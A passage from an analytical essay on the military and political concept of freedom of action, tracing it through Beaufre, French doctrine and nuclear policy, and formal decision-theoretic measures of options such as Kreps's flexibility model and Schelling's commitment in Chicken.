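Beaufre foresaw France's political difficulties in Algeria but misjudged its military position. Theatrum Belli reports that in 1956, while serving there, he thought the French army was fighting with its back to the wall because Tunisia and Morocco had just become independent. Few officers agreed with him. He also strongly doubted the frontier barrier, which he considered a new Maginot Line. It proved to be one of the most effective things the French built, and in his book he recommends closing frontiers this way, citing Algeria as an example.

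Other well-informed people misjudged the politics. In May 1958 settlers and officers in Algiers rebelled and helped bring Charles de Gaulle back to power, because they expected him to keep Algeria French. An observer that summer would have had good reason to think France's freedom of action had grown, since it had a strong leader, a determined army and a nearly closed frontier. But in September 1959 de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination, and in March 1962 his government signed a ceasefire that led to independence in July.

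Beaufre himself supplies the best rival explanation when he remarks that the two sides usually have very unequal stakes. The guerrillas are fighting for everything, whereas the other side is defending "only relatively marginal interests". If that is right, France might eventually have left even if the FLN had been poor at diplomacy. "Marginal" is too simple a description of France's interests in Algeria, which was legally part of France and had about a million European inhabitants. But most people in mainland France were not prepared to make sacrifices for it indefinitely, and de Gaulle came to see the war as an obstacle to modernising the economy and the army. About nine in ten voters in mainland France approved the settlement in April 1962.

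The FLN's diplomacy clearly narrowed what the French army could do across the border, but its part in changing French opinion is much less certain. Beaufre could answer that diplomacy abroad made the French tired of the war at home. He says that world opinion shapes opinion in the adversary's country, but he offers no evidence of this for France. Conscription, casualties and the fear of a military coup would have worn down French voters even without diplomacy at the United Nations.

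### South Africa's "total strategy"

South Africa's white minority government drew on Beaufre's ideas when it adopted a "total national strategy" in its 1977 defence white paper. South African officers had studied his work, and Military Strategy Magazine credits him with coining the term "total strategy", under which the government itself coordinates every kind of means. P. W. Botha, the defence minister who became prime minister in 1978, said the country faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow. He gave the State Security Council great influence over policy and set up a network of committees in which soldiers, police and civil servants jointly managed repression and local improvements such as housing. South African forces raided neighbouring states and supplied weapons to rebels there, and in 1984 Mozambique agreed to stop helping the African National Congress (ANC), the main black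 liberation movement. In Beaufre's terms, South Africa was trying to remove the enemy's bases across the border.

Botha's strategy did not save apartheid. A new constitution gave Coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of parliament but still excluded the black majority, and a revolt broke out in the townships in September 1984. The next year foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and in 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions. F. W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha in 1989, dismantled the security committees and lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, and the ANC won the first election open to all in 1994. A follower of Beaufre could plausibly argue that Botha copied the machinery but ignored the advice about reform and a political line that others could accept, while the ANC and its supporters abroad conducted the better exterior manoeuvre. But the end of the Cold War, which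 no one in South Africa controlled, also removed much of the government's claim to Western support.

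## What do French doctrine and policy mean by freedom of action today?

French officers learn freedom of action as one of three principles of war. French governments use the same phrase for the state's ability to judge a situation, decide what to do and act without needing another state's consent.

### From an open list to three principles

The three principles in current French doctrine are freedom of action, economy of forces (or of means) and concentration of efforts. The first two come from Foch's open-ended list. Shurkin notes that Foch discussed concentration at length but never named it as a principle. Security and free disposal of forces, which Foch also listed, no longer count as principles in their own right. This changes little, since Foch valued security largely because it protects freedom of action.

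The armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2013) defined the principle of freedom of action as keeping enough initiative and "rester maître de ses choix" (remaining master of one's choices). It defined concentration of efforts as making different efforts reinforce one another, which involves more than massing troops. Economy of forces means giving an action the means it needs, with more concern for efficiency than for thrift.

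This definition of freedom of action covers independence from the enemy and range of choice, but not the subordinate's discretion, which was Foch's starting point. That discretion does appear in CDEC's *Concept d’emploi des forces terrestres* (2021), the French army's statement of how it expects to fight. The document opens with a notice that doctrine is a guide "qui préserve la liberté d'action du chef" (which preserves the commander's freedom of action) and does not bind him. It also tells the lowest levels of command to seize opportunities, guided by a shared understanding of what their superiors want. Foch asked for the same thing, which he called active discipline.

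The three principles support one another over a campaign but compete at any given moment. Suppose a brigade commander has three battalions, and the enemy could attack across either of two bridges. If he puts a battalion at each bridge, he has one left to use as he likes. If half a battalion can hold each bridge for long enough, he can keep two. Economy of forces has given him more freedom of action, and he can concentrate both battalions where he chooses. But once he has committed them, he has no reserve and little choice until the attack succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the enemy has to react to him, and he regains his freedom of action.

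Sensors and drones have made it more dangerous to concentrate troops, because an enemy can now see them gather and strike them from far away. The army hopes that networked vehicles will let dispersed units combine their fire, which helps explain why CICDE stopped defining concentration as massing troops.

Official texts don't clearly rank freedom of action first. The French army put it first in a 2008 manual, and CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, also put it first. But *Action aéroterrestre future* (2025), a look ahead to 2040 by the army's Commandement du combat futur, lists it last.

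Staff-college writers go further. Rodier's student paper *Des principes de la guerre aujourd'hui, pourquoi faire ?*, written in the late 1990s or later, asserts the primacy of freedom of action and quotes General de la Maisonneuve, who called the struggle for it "l'essence de la stratégie". Motte, Soutou and colleagues (2018) start from Beaufre's definition of strategy in *La mesure de la force*, the École de guerre's strategy treatise. They write that manoeuvre ultimately aims to take away the enemy's freedom of action, so that he can only react and becomes predictable.

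They also find three faults in Beaufre's definition. It does not mention that a side can threaten force without using it. It leaves politics implicit, so it would also fit a drunken brawl. Worst of all, it stresses will so much that a strategist may forget how limited his means are. This last fault matters most for freedom of action, because an army with few means has few choices, however determined it is.

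### Should the list be longer?

In 1992 Admiral Guy Labouérie proposed two more principles. One was uncertainty, which means keeping the enemy unsure of what one will do, where, when and why. The other was *foudroyance*, a sudden blow that breaks the enemy's rhythm and keeps him a step behind. According to Shurkin, the army adopted both in a 2016 document, bringing its principles to five. In June 2019 the army's doctrine centre, CDEC, brought together seventeen nations in Paris to discuss the principles of war in 2035. Participants suggested adding agility, comprehension, proportionality and resilience (CDEC, 2019).

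General de Braquilanges, writing in Theatrum Belli, suspects that people add to the original three principles because they are afraid of looking conventional. He sees surprise, uncertainty, overwhelming speed and "critical mass" (the minimum number of troops an operation needs) only as conditions for applying those three.

This reply would also exclude principles he wants to keep. Economy of forces is a condition of freedom of action, as the brigade at the two bridges illustrates, and nobody proposes to drop it. A better reason to keep the list short is that surprise and shock suit some operations and harm others, whereas a peacekeeping force needs freedom of action as much as an invading one does. Peacekeepers often want the local militias to know exactly what they will do, and a sudden crushing blow could start the war they were sent to prevent.

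The army seems to have adopted Braquilanges's view. *Commandement du combat futur* names only the three principles and places eight "factors of operational superiority", such as mass, protection and endurance, beneath them. Stunning the enemy, which is close to Labouérie's *foudroyance*, has moved further down, to a list of ten skills. The army's chief of staff, General Pierre Schill, states in the preface that the book is not doctrine, so this position may not be final.

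The tidied list still has some overlap. Its eighth factor, initiative, is defined as the power to anticipate, take autonomous decisions and exploit opportunities. That is almost what CICDE meant by freedom of action, so it is hard to see how one serves the other.

The participants in 2019 agreed more readily that following the old principles now requires different things. According to Shurkin, they thought freedom of action requires access to information, protected networks and political legitimacy, the last because public opinion at home often limits what a commander may do. Beaufre had said much the same about Algeria and Suez.

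### Judging, deciding and acting alone

The government's *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025) sets out French security policy to 2030 and uses "freedom of action" at several levels. The military sense is close to CICDE's. The review describes areas where "la liberté d'action est contestée" (freedom of action is contested) because an enemy uses missiles, drones and air defences to keep others out. France therefore wants forces that can open an offensive in such an area by themselves.

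A few pages later, the phrase refers to the president alone. Nuclear forces that are always ready protect France from strategic surprise and so contribute to "la liberté d'action du Président de la République" (the president's freedom of action). Here the phrase means that the president still has a choice in a crisis, because no sudden attack can take away the means of responding.

President Emmanuel Macron used the term most broadly in a 2020 speech quoted in the review, saying that nuclear deterrence guarantees "notre liberté d'appréciation, de décision et d'action" (our freedom to judge, decide and act). Poirier had defined freedom of action as the freedom to choose and hence to decide. Macron adds judgment before the decision and action after it, and a state can lack freedom at any of the three steps. In the 1991 Gulf War, France could decide for itself whether to fight, but it relied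 heavily on American satellite images to know what was happening. At Suez it could judge and decide for itself, but it could not act without Britain.

The Ministère des Armées' 2026 brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* describes how much work this independence requires. France designs and builds its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and sends orders over its own communications network. It also needs a national programme to produce tritium, a gas used in the warheads, because half of any stock decays every twelve years. A state that stopped this work would lose its freedom of action even if no enemy acted against it.

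Rodier made a similar point about knowledge. He thought France had endangered its freedom of action when it stopped nuclear testing and dismantled its test sites, because it could no longer return to testing if the technology changed. The ministry answers that simulation now guarantees the warheads.

Much of this policy uses Beaufre's language. The *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* calls deterrence a "dialectique des volontés" (dialectic of wills) and applies his two-sided idea of freedom of action to conventional forces. Strong conventional forces give France more ways to respond and push an adversary towards the least violent forms of aggression. An adversary who cannot seize something quickly and present it as an accomplished fact must either give up or reveal how far he is prepared to go.

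### Poirier's case for deciding alone

Poirier argued that if France could not decide for itself, it would become the object of other states' policies. The argument depends on the danger of nuclear war. A government that defends an ally with nuclear weapons risks its own cities, so the ally can never be sure that it will do so. If France relied on the United States for its survival, the American government would decide when to resist, when to escalate and what to concede, and France would have to live with the results.

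A small nuclear force can be enough to avoid this. Let G be what an aggressor hopes to gain, D the damage the victim could do in return and p the likelihood, in the aggressor's eyes, that the victim would really do it. He should hold back if

p × D > G

An attacker would gain less by defeating France than by defeating the United States or Russia, so France can deter an attack by threatening less damage. France still follows this reasoning when it rejects parity with larger arsenals. The same reasoning explains why Macron could order more warheads in 2026 and deny that he was joining an arms race. If enemy defences improve, fewer warheads get through, and France needs more of them to threaten the same damage.

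The same reasoning shows why Poirier's argument is about the decision to strike as well as the weapons. Suppose an aggressor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Paris would strike back and a 30 per cent chance that Washington would. If their decisions were independent, the chance of a strike would be 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) if both had to agree, and 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if either could act alone. These figures are hypothetical, and in a real crisis each government would influence the other, but the example still illustrates the review's claim that several independent centres of decision within NATO complicate an aggressor's calculations.

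Poirier's argument therefore allows alliances but rules out an allied veto and any treaty that would automatically commit French nuclear forces. French policy roughly matches this. France left NATO's integrated command in 1966 while remaining in the alliance, and although it rejoined the command in 2009, it still takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning.

However, the choice between making policy and being subject to it is too stark. Germany has no nuclear weapons and has shaped European policy at least as much as France has. Nuclear weapons also protect a state against only some kinds of pressure. They would not have helped Britain defend sterling in 1956, and they do little to reduce French industry's dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies, which the review calls a significant weakness.

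### The 2026 offer to European allies

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, described the missile submarine *Le Téméraire* as "gardien ultime de notre liberté d'action, de notre indépendance" (ultimate guardian of our freedom of action, of our independence). Freedom of action here means independence. An enemy cannot find the submarine, so he cannot destroy France's ability to retaliate and therefore cannot blackmail France into giving way. The submarine adds little to France's range of choice, since it can only threaten enormous destruction. The nuclear-armed aircraft add more, because a president can visibly put them on alert and then stand them down.

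In the same speech, Macron offered European allies what he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Eight countries, including Britain, Germany and Poland, agreed to take part in talks. Partners may join French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces, and France may at times station part of its nuclear air force on their territory. But France will not share the decision to use the weapons, the planning, or the definition of the vital interests they protect. It also will not give a guarantee in the strict sense. Macron argued that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

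Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) interprets this as an update of de Gaulle's policy that gives partners a greater stake and keeps command in French hands. The European element also has precedents. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, Fayet (2026) traces the idea that events abroad can affect France's vital interests back to the 1972 defence white paper. She adds that attempts to discuss this idea with European partners after the Cold War often achieved little.

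Poirier's argument helps to explain why. If relying on another country's nuclear decision makes a country the object of the other's policy, this is as true of Poland relying on France as of France relying on the United States. In his foreword to the 2025 review, Macron complained that Europeans had let others decide the most important things for them. Yet under forward deterrence a French president would make the most important decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, for eight other countries. Macron can reply that these countries already depend on Washington, and that a second protector with its own interests in Europe leaves them better off. The figures of 9 and 51 per cent above support this reply, provided an aggressor believes that Paris might act.

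France gives up some independence as well. Macron declared that independence "ne peut être la solitude" (cannot be solitude) and admitted that Europe badly lacks early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, all of which he wants partners to help supply. If French leaders come to rely on a shared European system to detect incoming missiles, they will still decide alone how to respond, but they will depend partly on their partners to assess the threat. French aircraft can disperse across Europe only if the host governments let them in.

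### Beaufre's Chinese readers

Kumpe (2016), in *André Beaufre in Contemporary Chinese Strategic Thinking*, reports that the scholar Niu Xianzhong called Beaufre the Western Sun Tzu, born 2,500 years late. Sun Tzu wrote that a clever fighter imposes his will on the enemy without letting the enemy do the same to him. Niu thought this maxim had the same aim as Beaufre's plan with an answer to every reaction, which was to secure one's own freedom of action. The parallel is fair, but Beaufre never mentions Sun Tzu, and the maxim would fit Foch just as well. Kumpe thinks it very likely that Chinese strategists have studied Beaufre extensively. His evidence is a Chinese survey that lists Beaufre's main book among the 31 most valuable Western works on war, and an institute for Sun Tzu studies that recommends Niu's book. This shows that Chinese readers respect Beaufre, but not that he has influenced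 Chinese policy, and Niu himself taught in Taiwan. One passage Kumpe quotes on Beaufre's theory makes freedom of action a country's "ultimate purpose", although Beaufre had treated it only as a means.

### Does the phrase still mean one thing?

A battalion or a state has freedom of action if it can choose a course and carry it out despite opposition. In that sense, the phrase has kept the same meaning since Foch. But a battalion commander needs the freedom to carry out a purpose that others have set, whereas a government sets its own. An officer who claimed the same freedom as a government, by deciding for himself what the national interest required, would be committing the indiscipline that Foch condemned.

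Allies also affect freedom of action differently at the two levels. A battalion with a friendly unit on its flank needs fewer troops to protect itself, so it can do more. A government with allies also needs fewer of its own forces for protection, but it may need its allies' consent to act. Braquilanges recommends coalitions as a way to economise forces, but wants France to keep its own judgement and the ability to act alone when a situation is urgent.

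The two kinds of freedom can even be opposed. The captain of the missile submarine *Le Téméraire* protects France's freedom of action but has almost no discretion over the nuclear weapons on board. Macron said that one such submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War. According to the Ministère des Armées, only the president can order the use of these weapons, and a separate system of controls under the prime minister prevents any other use.

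## Can freedom of action serve as a common currency of strategic power?

Beaufre thought of strategy as a struggle in which each side tries to keep its own freedom of action and take away the other's. If he was right, tanks, allies, credit and a good reputation all matter because each gives its owner more options or leaves the enemy with fewer. Like money, freedom of action can be used to compare the value of such different things, but only under fairly strict conditions. It serves badly for money's other two functions, exchanging one thing for another and storing value for later.

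### Counting options

The simplest way to measure freedom is to count the available options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) gave this method a precise defence by asking how one could rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They set three conditions, which Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, restate with restaurant menus. Applied to armies and roads, they are:

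1. An army with only one road has the same freedom whichever road it is.
2. Two roads give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If two armies each gain the same new road, the order between them does not change.

Together, these harmless-looking conditions make freedom depend only on the number of options. Suppose one army has roads a and b and another has c and d. By the first condition, a alone ties with c alone, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {c, b}. Likewise, b alone ties with d alone, so adding c to both makes {c, b} tie with {c, d}. The two armies are therefore equally free, whatever the four roads are like. Since {a, b} beats {a}, adding a road e to both means that {a, b, e} beats {a, e}, and therefore every set of two roads. The argument extends to sets of any size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting rule a "naive principle".

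Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, identified which condition is responsible by weakening the second and third. Under his weaker second condition, an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it. Under his weaker third, adding the same option to both sets may turn a lead into a tie but may not reverse it. Three kinds of ranking then remain: counting options, counting them up to some maximum, and treating all sets as equally free. None of these depends on what the options are, so the first condition is mainly responsible. Counting up to a maximum is a little closer to military experience, since a general benefits greatly from a second road but hardly at all from a twelfth.

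The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first condition with an example that Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) quote in *Ranking Sets of Objects*. One man is allowed to hop home on one leg but not to walk, and another is allowed to walk but not to hop. Each has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. Foch also judged options by more than their number when he ruled out the shortest of his three routes to Bitche as too exposed.

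Standard economics values a set of options by the best one in it. Sen (1987) objects in *Freedom of Choice* that, on this view, a consumer loses nothing if every option except the one he would have chosen disappears. He points out that a person who fasts may eat as little as one who starves, but could have eaten more. Sen thought that being able to choose might be valuable in itself. Strategists have a more practical reason to value options they don't use, because the enemy has to guard against them. The Allies never landed near Calais in 1944, but the possibility kept a German army there for weeks after the Normandy landings.

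It is harder than it looks to give some credit for choice while ignoring worthless options. Barberà and colleagues report a short proof by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden. Suppose an army can use a good road or a bad track, and every sensible commander would prefer the road. Three statements all seem reasonable:

- Gaining the road gives more freedom to an army that had only the track.
- Gaining the track gives no more freedom to an army that already had the road.
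- An army with only the road and an army with only the track are equally free, since neither has any choice.

By the first statement, having both the road and the track ranks above having only the track. By the third, the track ranks equally with the road, and by the second, the road ranks equally with having both. Having both would then rank above itself, which is impossible. Johan Gustafsson derives a similar contradiction from five conditions in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*.

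A strategist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the third statement, because he values freedom for what he can do with it and has no reason to rank a useless track as highly as a road. But he then has to say how much each option is worth and for what purpose. Sen called this kind of weighting "inescapably evaluational". A measure of freedom of action therefore has to start from an aim, and its results will differ from one aim to another.

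### Options for purposes one does not yet know

Governments often have to build forces before they know what they will need them for. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a similar problem, in which a person first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. He assumed that a set is always at least as good as any part of it. He also allowed two sets together to be strictly better than either one, which makes no sense for someone who already knows what he will pick. It makes good sense for someone who may want different things later. In the notation of the economist Philipp Sadowski, Kreps's value for a set of options A is

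V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) × max uₛ(x), taking the best x in A

Here s is a possible future situation, μ(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is the value of option x in that situation. One finds the value of the best option in each situation, then averages these values, weighting each by the situation's probability.

Suppose a commander is equally likely to be ordered to relieve a fortress in the north or to cut a railway in the south. The north road is worth 8 for the first task and 2 for the second, so on its own it is worth an average of 5. The south road is worth 1 and 6, an average of 3.5. With both roads open, he can take whichever suits the order, so the pair is worth (8 + 6) / 2 = 7. A middle road worth 7 for the first task and 5 for the second would be the best single road, with an average of 6, but it would add nothing for a commander who already had the other two.

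This result complicates the comparison with money. The value of an option depends on which other options its owner has, whereas a ten-euro note buys the same goods however much else its owner has.

Foster adds that if every possible order of preference is equally likely, one way of extending Kreps's approach ranks sets of options by their size alone. (Alexander Turner's POWER, a formal measure used in arguments about AI risk, also averages over many possible goals.) Counting options can therefore suit someone who has no idea what he will want, but a general staff is rarely so ignorant. In 1936 French planners could not know when Germany would next move, but they knew fairly well that Germany was the country to worry about.

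Aims can also change because options disappear. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, after which he comes to prefer farming. Measured by his new preferences, Bob has lost no freedom, which is hard to believe. Costella argues that a ranking can avoid this result if it also considers what having an option lets a person express about himself. Governments have the same problem, but this remedy is difficult to apply to them. When France left Algeria, it lost a great deal of freedom of action judged by its aims of 1954, but gained some judged by de Gaulle's aims in 1962, because the war had been tying up an army and a budget that he wanted for other things. Anyone who claims that a state's freedom of action has grown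 has to say which aims and which date they mean.

### Three routes against two

The enemy's ability to interfere is a bigger problem for counting routes than uncertainty about aims is. Suppose everyone agrees what each route is worth in two positions. Position A has three routes, worth 10, 2 and 1, and position B has two, worth 9 each. The enemy can block one route, which makes it worthless.

Position A has more routes than position B, three to two, and its best route is worth 10, against 9 for B's. But the enemy will block A's best route, and the best one left will be worth only 2. In position B, a route worth 9 will stay open whichever one he blocks. Counting the routes left after the block doesn't show B's advantage, since A still has two and B only one.

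What matters is how good the next-best option is. If the enemy can block k routes, a position is worth whatever its route number k + 1 is worth, ranked from the best down. This makes the ranking depend on the enemy's strength:

| Routes the enemy can block | A's best remaining route | B's best remaining route | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | A |
| One | 2 | 9 | B |
| Two | 1 | 0 | A |

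Studying the positions alone therefore cannot show which gives more freedom of action, because the ranking changes twice as the enemy grows stronger. A's worst route, which seems superfluous, is the only one it has left against an enemy who can block two.

Bervoets's *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (2006) offers a general method for cases like this. He notes that a person's freedom can change when other people gain options, even if their own stay the same. For example, a man who likes to walk in a forest may stop going there once a new law allows his neighbours to hunt in it. One of Bervoets's two measures, MaxMin, takes the worst possible result of each course of action and compares situations by the best of these worst results.

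The measure gives 2 in position A and 9 in position B only if the course of action is a plan that depends on what the enemy does. "Take the first route" could fail completely in either position, because the enemy might block it. "Wait to see which route he blocks, then take the best one left" secures those values. This is a simple example of Beaufre's plan with an answer to every reaction. It works only if the commander learns of the block before he has to commit his troops, which the list of routes does not show.

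If the commander must choose without knowing which route the enemy is guarding, he does worse in both positions. In B he should toss a coin, which gives him 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average. In A he should take the best route only one time in six and the second-best otherwise, because the enemy will usually be waiting on the best one. This gives him about 1.7 against an enemy who responds well. Good, timely scouting therefore adds 4.5 to his average result in B but only about 0.3 in A, where his alternatives are poor.

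The result also depends on whether there is an enemy. Suppose bad weather closes one route, and the chance that it closes the best route in A is p. By Kreps's method, A is worth 10 − 8p and B is worth 9, so A is better if p is less than one in eight. Weather closes routes regardless of their value, so a position that is risky in war may be perfectly good on a peacetime exercise.

These calculations show that freedom of action can be measured. Unlike an amount of money, however, each measurement applies only to a position against a particular enemy, for a particular aim, with a particular amount of warning.

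### Can one kind of power buy another?

Political scientists use "fungibility" to mean the degree to which power useful for one purpose can serve another. Money is highly fungible because the same sum can buy bread, rifles or legal advice.

The American political scientist David Baldwin has argued since the 1970s that power is much less fungible than money. In his view, calling a state powerful makes little sense without specifying over whom and with regard to what. In a 1979 article he wrote that someone who owns oil can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot readily turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. Another of his examples is the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in January 1968. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, but they did not help it rescue the ship, and North Korea held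 the crew for eleven months.

Baldwin thought observers are so often surprised when a strong state loses to a weak one because they add up resources as if they were cash. They then conclude that the strong state lacked the skill or will to use its resources. Baldwin's simpler explanation was that the resources suited a different task.

Robert Art, another American political scientist, thought that such arguments underrated armed force. *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (Art, 1996) describes two ways in which force affects non-military matters. The first is spillover, in which states that feel secure under another state's military protection can trade and invest more freely, and the protector influences the terms. The second is linkage, in which a government deliberately ties military protection to another issue.

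A 1967 bargain shows how linkage can work. While the American and West German governments were arguing over who should pay for the American troops in Germany, the president of the German central bank promised in writing that the bank would not exchange its dollars for American gold. Germany's need for the troops thus helped to defend the dollar, which the troops could not have done directly.

Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). The disagreement is largely one of degree, since Baldwin accepts that most kinds of power have more than one use and Art never claimed that force was as convenient as money. Art's case shows that exchange happens, but it gives less support to the idea of a currency, because each exchange needed a partner who happened to want what was on offer, which is closer to barter. The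 United States could get monetary help from West Germany, which needed protection from the Soviet Union, but France expected to defend itself and was exchanging its own dollars for gold in the same years.

States can trade freedom of action itself in this way. In October 1954 West Germany promised its future allies that it would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In May 1955 the occupation ended and West Germany joined NATO. It had given up some choices and gained others that its government valued more. Yet no one could have said how many conventional divisions, or how much control over foreign policy, one renounced weapon was worth. The terms were specific to that negotiation and could not be used to value concessions in the next.

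Freedom of action works best as a common currency within a single campaign. An uncommitted reserve is the nearest thing an army has to cash, because its commander can use it for attack, defence or pursuit on any part of the front it can reach in time. On 16 May 1940 Winston Churchill asked General Gamelin where the French strategic reserve was and, by Churchill's account, Gamelin replied that there was none. France still had dozens of divisions, but most were already fighting or in the wrong place, and Gamelin could not form a reserve from them in the few days he had.

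Two sides with the same means may get different amounts of freedom from them. Sen made this point in reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed comparing people's advantages by all-purpose goods such as income and basic liberties. Sen argued that people differ in how well they can turn such goods into actual abilities. If two people own identical bicycles but one of them is disabled, they can't get about equally well. Similarly, an open road is more useful to an army with lorries, and a friendly vote at the United Nations is more effective against a government that worries about its reputation.

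### How long does an option keep?

Options tend to last less well than money. A person can save money and spend it years later, and inflation usually reduces its value slowly and for everyone at once. People who hold options often have to use resources to keep them.

The American build-up in Saudi Arabia in 1990 illustrates both problems. The troops sent in August were enough to defend the country, and the United States could have kept a force that size there for a long time by rotating units. In November President George Bush decided to roughly double it so that it could also drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. This added an important option, but there were not enough fresh units to relieve the larger force. It could not easily wait through the summer heat, and Ramadan would begin in mid-March. Gaining the ability to attack therefore shortened the time the government could give economic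 sanctions to work. The ground attack began on 24 February 1991.

A simple rule describes the choice between acting and waiting. Let V be the value of acting now, g the improvement one expects from waiting a month, h the chance that the enemy closes the option in the meantime, and c the cost of staying ready. Waiting is worthwhile only if

(1 − h)(V + g) − c > V

With V = 10, a one-in-ten chance of losing the option (h = 0.1) and c = 1, the expected improvement has to exceed 2.2. So a commander who keeps his options open in case he learns something useful should expect to learn quite a lot. Preserving freedom of action can also be bad advice because a side may spend resources on an option month after month (c) before the enemy removes it (h).

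Options can also decay without the enemy doing anything. After the battle of Jutland in 1916, the German High Seas Fleet spent most of the rest of the war in port. For two years this was a reasonable way to preserve its strength, and it also forced Britain to keep a larger fleet ready in case the Germans came out. But idleness, poor food and harsh discipline wore down the crews. At the end of October 1918 the fleet still had its freedom of action on paper, but when the admirals ordered a last battle, many sailors refused to sail, and the mutiny grew into a revolution. Options can also decay physically, as the tritium in French warheads does.

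Freedom of action has one advantage over money, in that using it can increase it. A general who commits his reserve and wins may end up with more choices than before. A strategist can therefore go wrong by saving options as he would save money. Holding back is sometimes the quickest way to lose them, because the enemy uses the time to close them off.

### Giving up choices on purpose

None of these difficulties challenges the assumption that a side is never worse off for having an additional option it understands and controls. The American economist Thomas Schelling rejected this assumption in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a negotiator can gain by binding himself, and wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who hoped to frighten it into retreating must reconsider.

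Game theorists usually illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can yield by swerving or keep going straight. In the table, the first number in each pair is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **You yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **You hold** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver wants to hold while the other yields, but a collision is the worst result for both. If neither can predict the other, the balanced solution is for each to hold half the time, so they collide one time in four. Yielding then averages (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5, and so does holding, at (4 + 1) / 2.

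Now suppose you throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, an image the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made famous. You can then only hold. The other driver gets 2 if he yields and 1 if you collide, so he yields and you get 4. Giving up one of your two options has raised your expected result from 2.5 to 4.

The other driver has to believe that your wheel is gone. Suppose he thinks there is a chance p that it is, and that you will otherwise yield. His expected payoff is 2p + 3(1 − p) if he yields and p + 4(1 − p) if he holds, so yielding is better for him only if p is more than a half. The commitment also has to come first, because two drivers who throw away their wheels at the same moment will both get 1.

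The Allied garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War was a real commitment of this kind. It had no hope of holding the city against the surrounding Soviet army and nowhere to retreat, so by any ordinary standard it had very little freedom of action. Schelling wrote bluntly that what these troops could do was die. If they did, an American president could hardly stay out of the war, and Soviet leaders knew it. The troops were useful because they removed a choice the president would otherwise have had.

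Having an option can be harmful even if nobody uses it. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. A voter who could prove how he had voted would be open to bribes and threats, so the law protects him by taking that ability away. Similarly, a government known to be able to pay ransoms gives kidnappers a reason to seize its citizens.

Economists have also studied people who prefer fewer options for reasons unrelated to an opponent. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's theory to cover someone who sometimes prefers commitment because of what he might later want. A government that fears its successor will lose its resolve may sign a binding treaty for that reason. Schelling's case is harder to fit into the French theory, because it arises from the struggle between two wills that Beaufre put at the centre of strategy.

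### What the French reply concedes

A follower of Beaufre can answer that strategy is about both sides' freedom of action. The driver who throws away his wheel gives up some of his own freedom in order to take more away from his opponent, who could previously hope to get 4 by holding course but can now get at most 2. This looks like an ordinary case of economy of forces.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the opponent can still hold or yield, as before. If we count options, you have gone from two to one and he still has two, so you are worse off. The reply works only if freedom of action means something other than the number of options each side has.

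MaxMin does not work here either, although it handled the blocked routes well. Before the commitment, you could guarantee yourself at least 2 by yielding. Afterwards you can guarantee only 1, because the other driver might be reckless enough to hold too. He can still guarantee himself 2 by yielding, so by this measure, too, the commitment made you worse off and left him unaffected.

The measure fails because it assumes that the enemy will do his worst. That is a fair assumption in the blocked-routes example, where whatever hurts you helps him. But in Chicken he also wants to avoid a collision, and the commitment relies on that, so explaining why it succeeds requires considering what he will do given what he wants. Bervoets distinguishes ex ante freedom, judged from the possible outcomes alone, from ex post freedom, judged from the outcomes that are likely once everyone's preferences are known.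 He chose to study the first, partly because he saw no obvious reason why a person's freedom should change when his neighbours' wishes do.

Freedom of action in this sense depends partly on what the enemy wants, which is usually what a strategist knows least about. Suppose the other driver in a game of chicken comes to regard yielding as worse than a collision, so that yielding when you hold your course is worth 0 to him instead of 2. Your own options and payoffs are unchanged, but he will now hold, and throwing away your steering wheel will get you killed. The Americans who bombed North Vietnam made this kind of mistake when they expected its leaders to give way at a level of pain that those leaders were prepared to bear.

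A second French reply is that the ability to commit is itself part of freedom of action, since a driver who can throw away his steering wheel has one more choice than a driver whose wheel is bolted on. This is right, and it is why Schelling's argument is no reason to start a conflict with few options. But it makes the theory harder to use, because a commander told to preserve his freedom of action will probably think he should leave the bridge behind him standing, when sometimes he ought to burn it.

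French nuclear policy has mostly left the president free to decide whether to act, which is why Macron would not give European partners a strict guarantee. This lets a president respond to the crisis that occurs, but an adversary may suspect that France would find a reason not to act. The Berlin garrison was meant to remove that kind of suspicion.

### Comparing positions within one conflict

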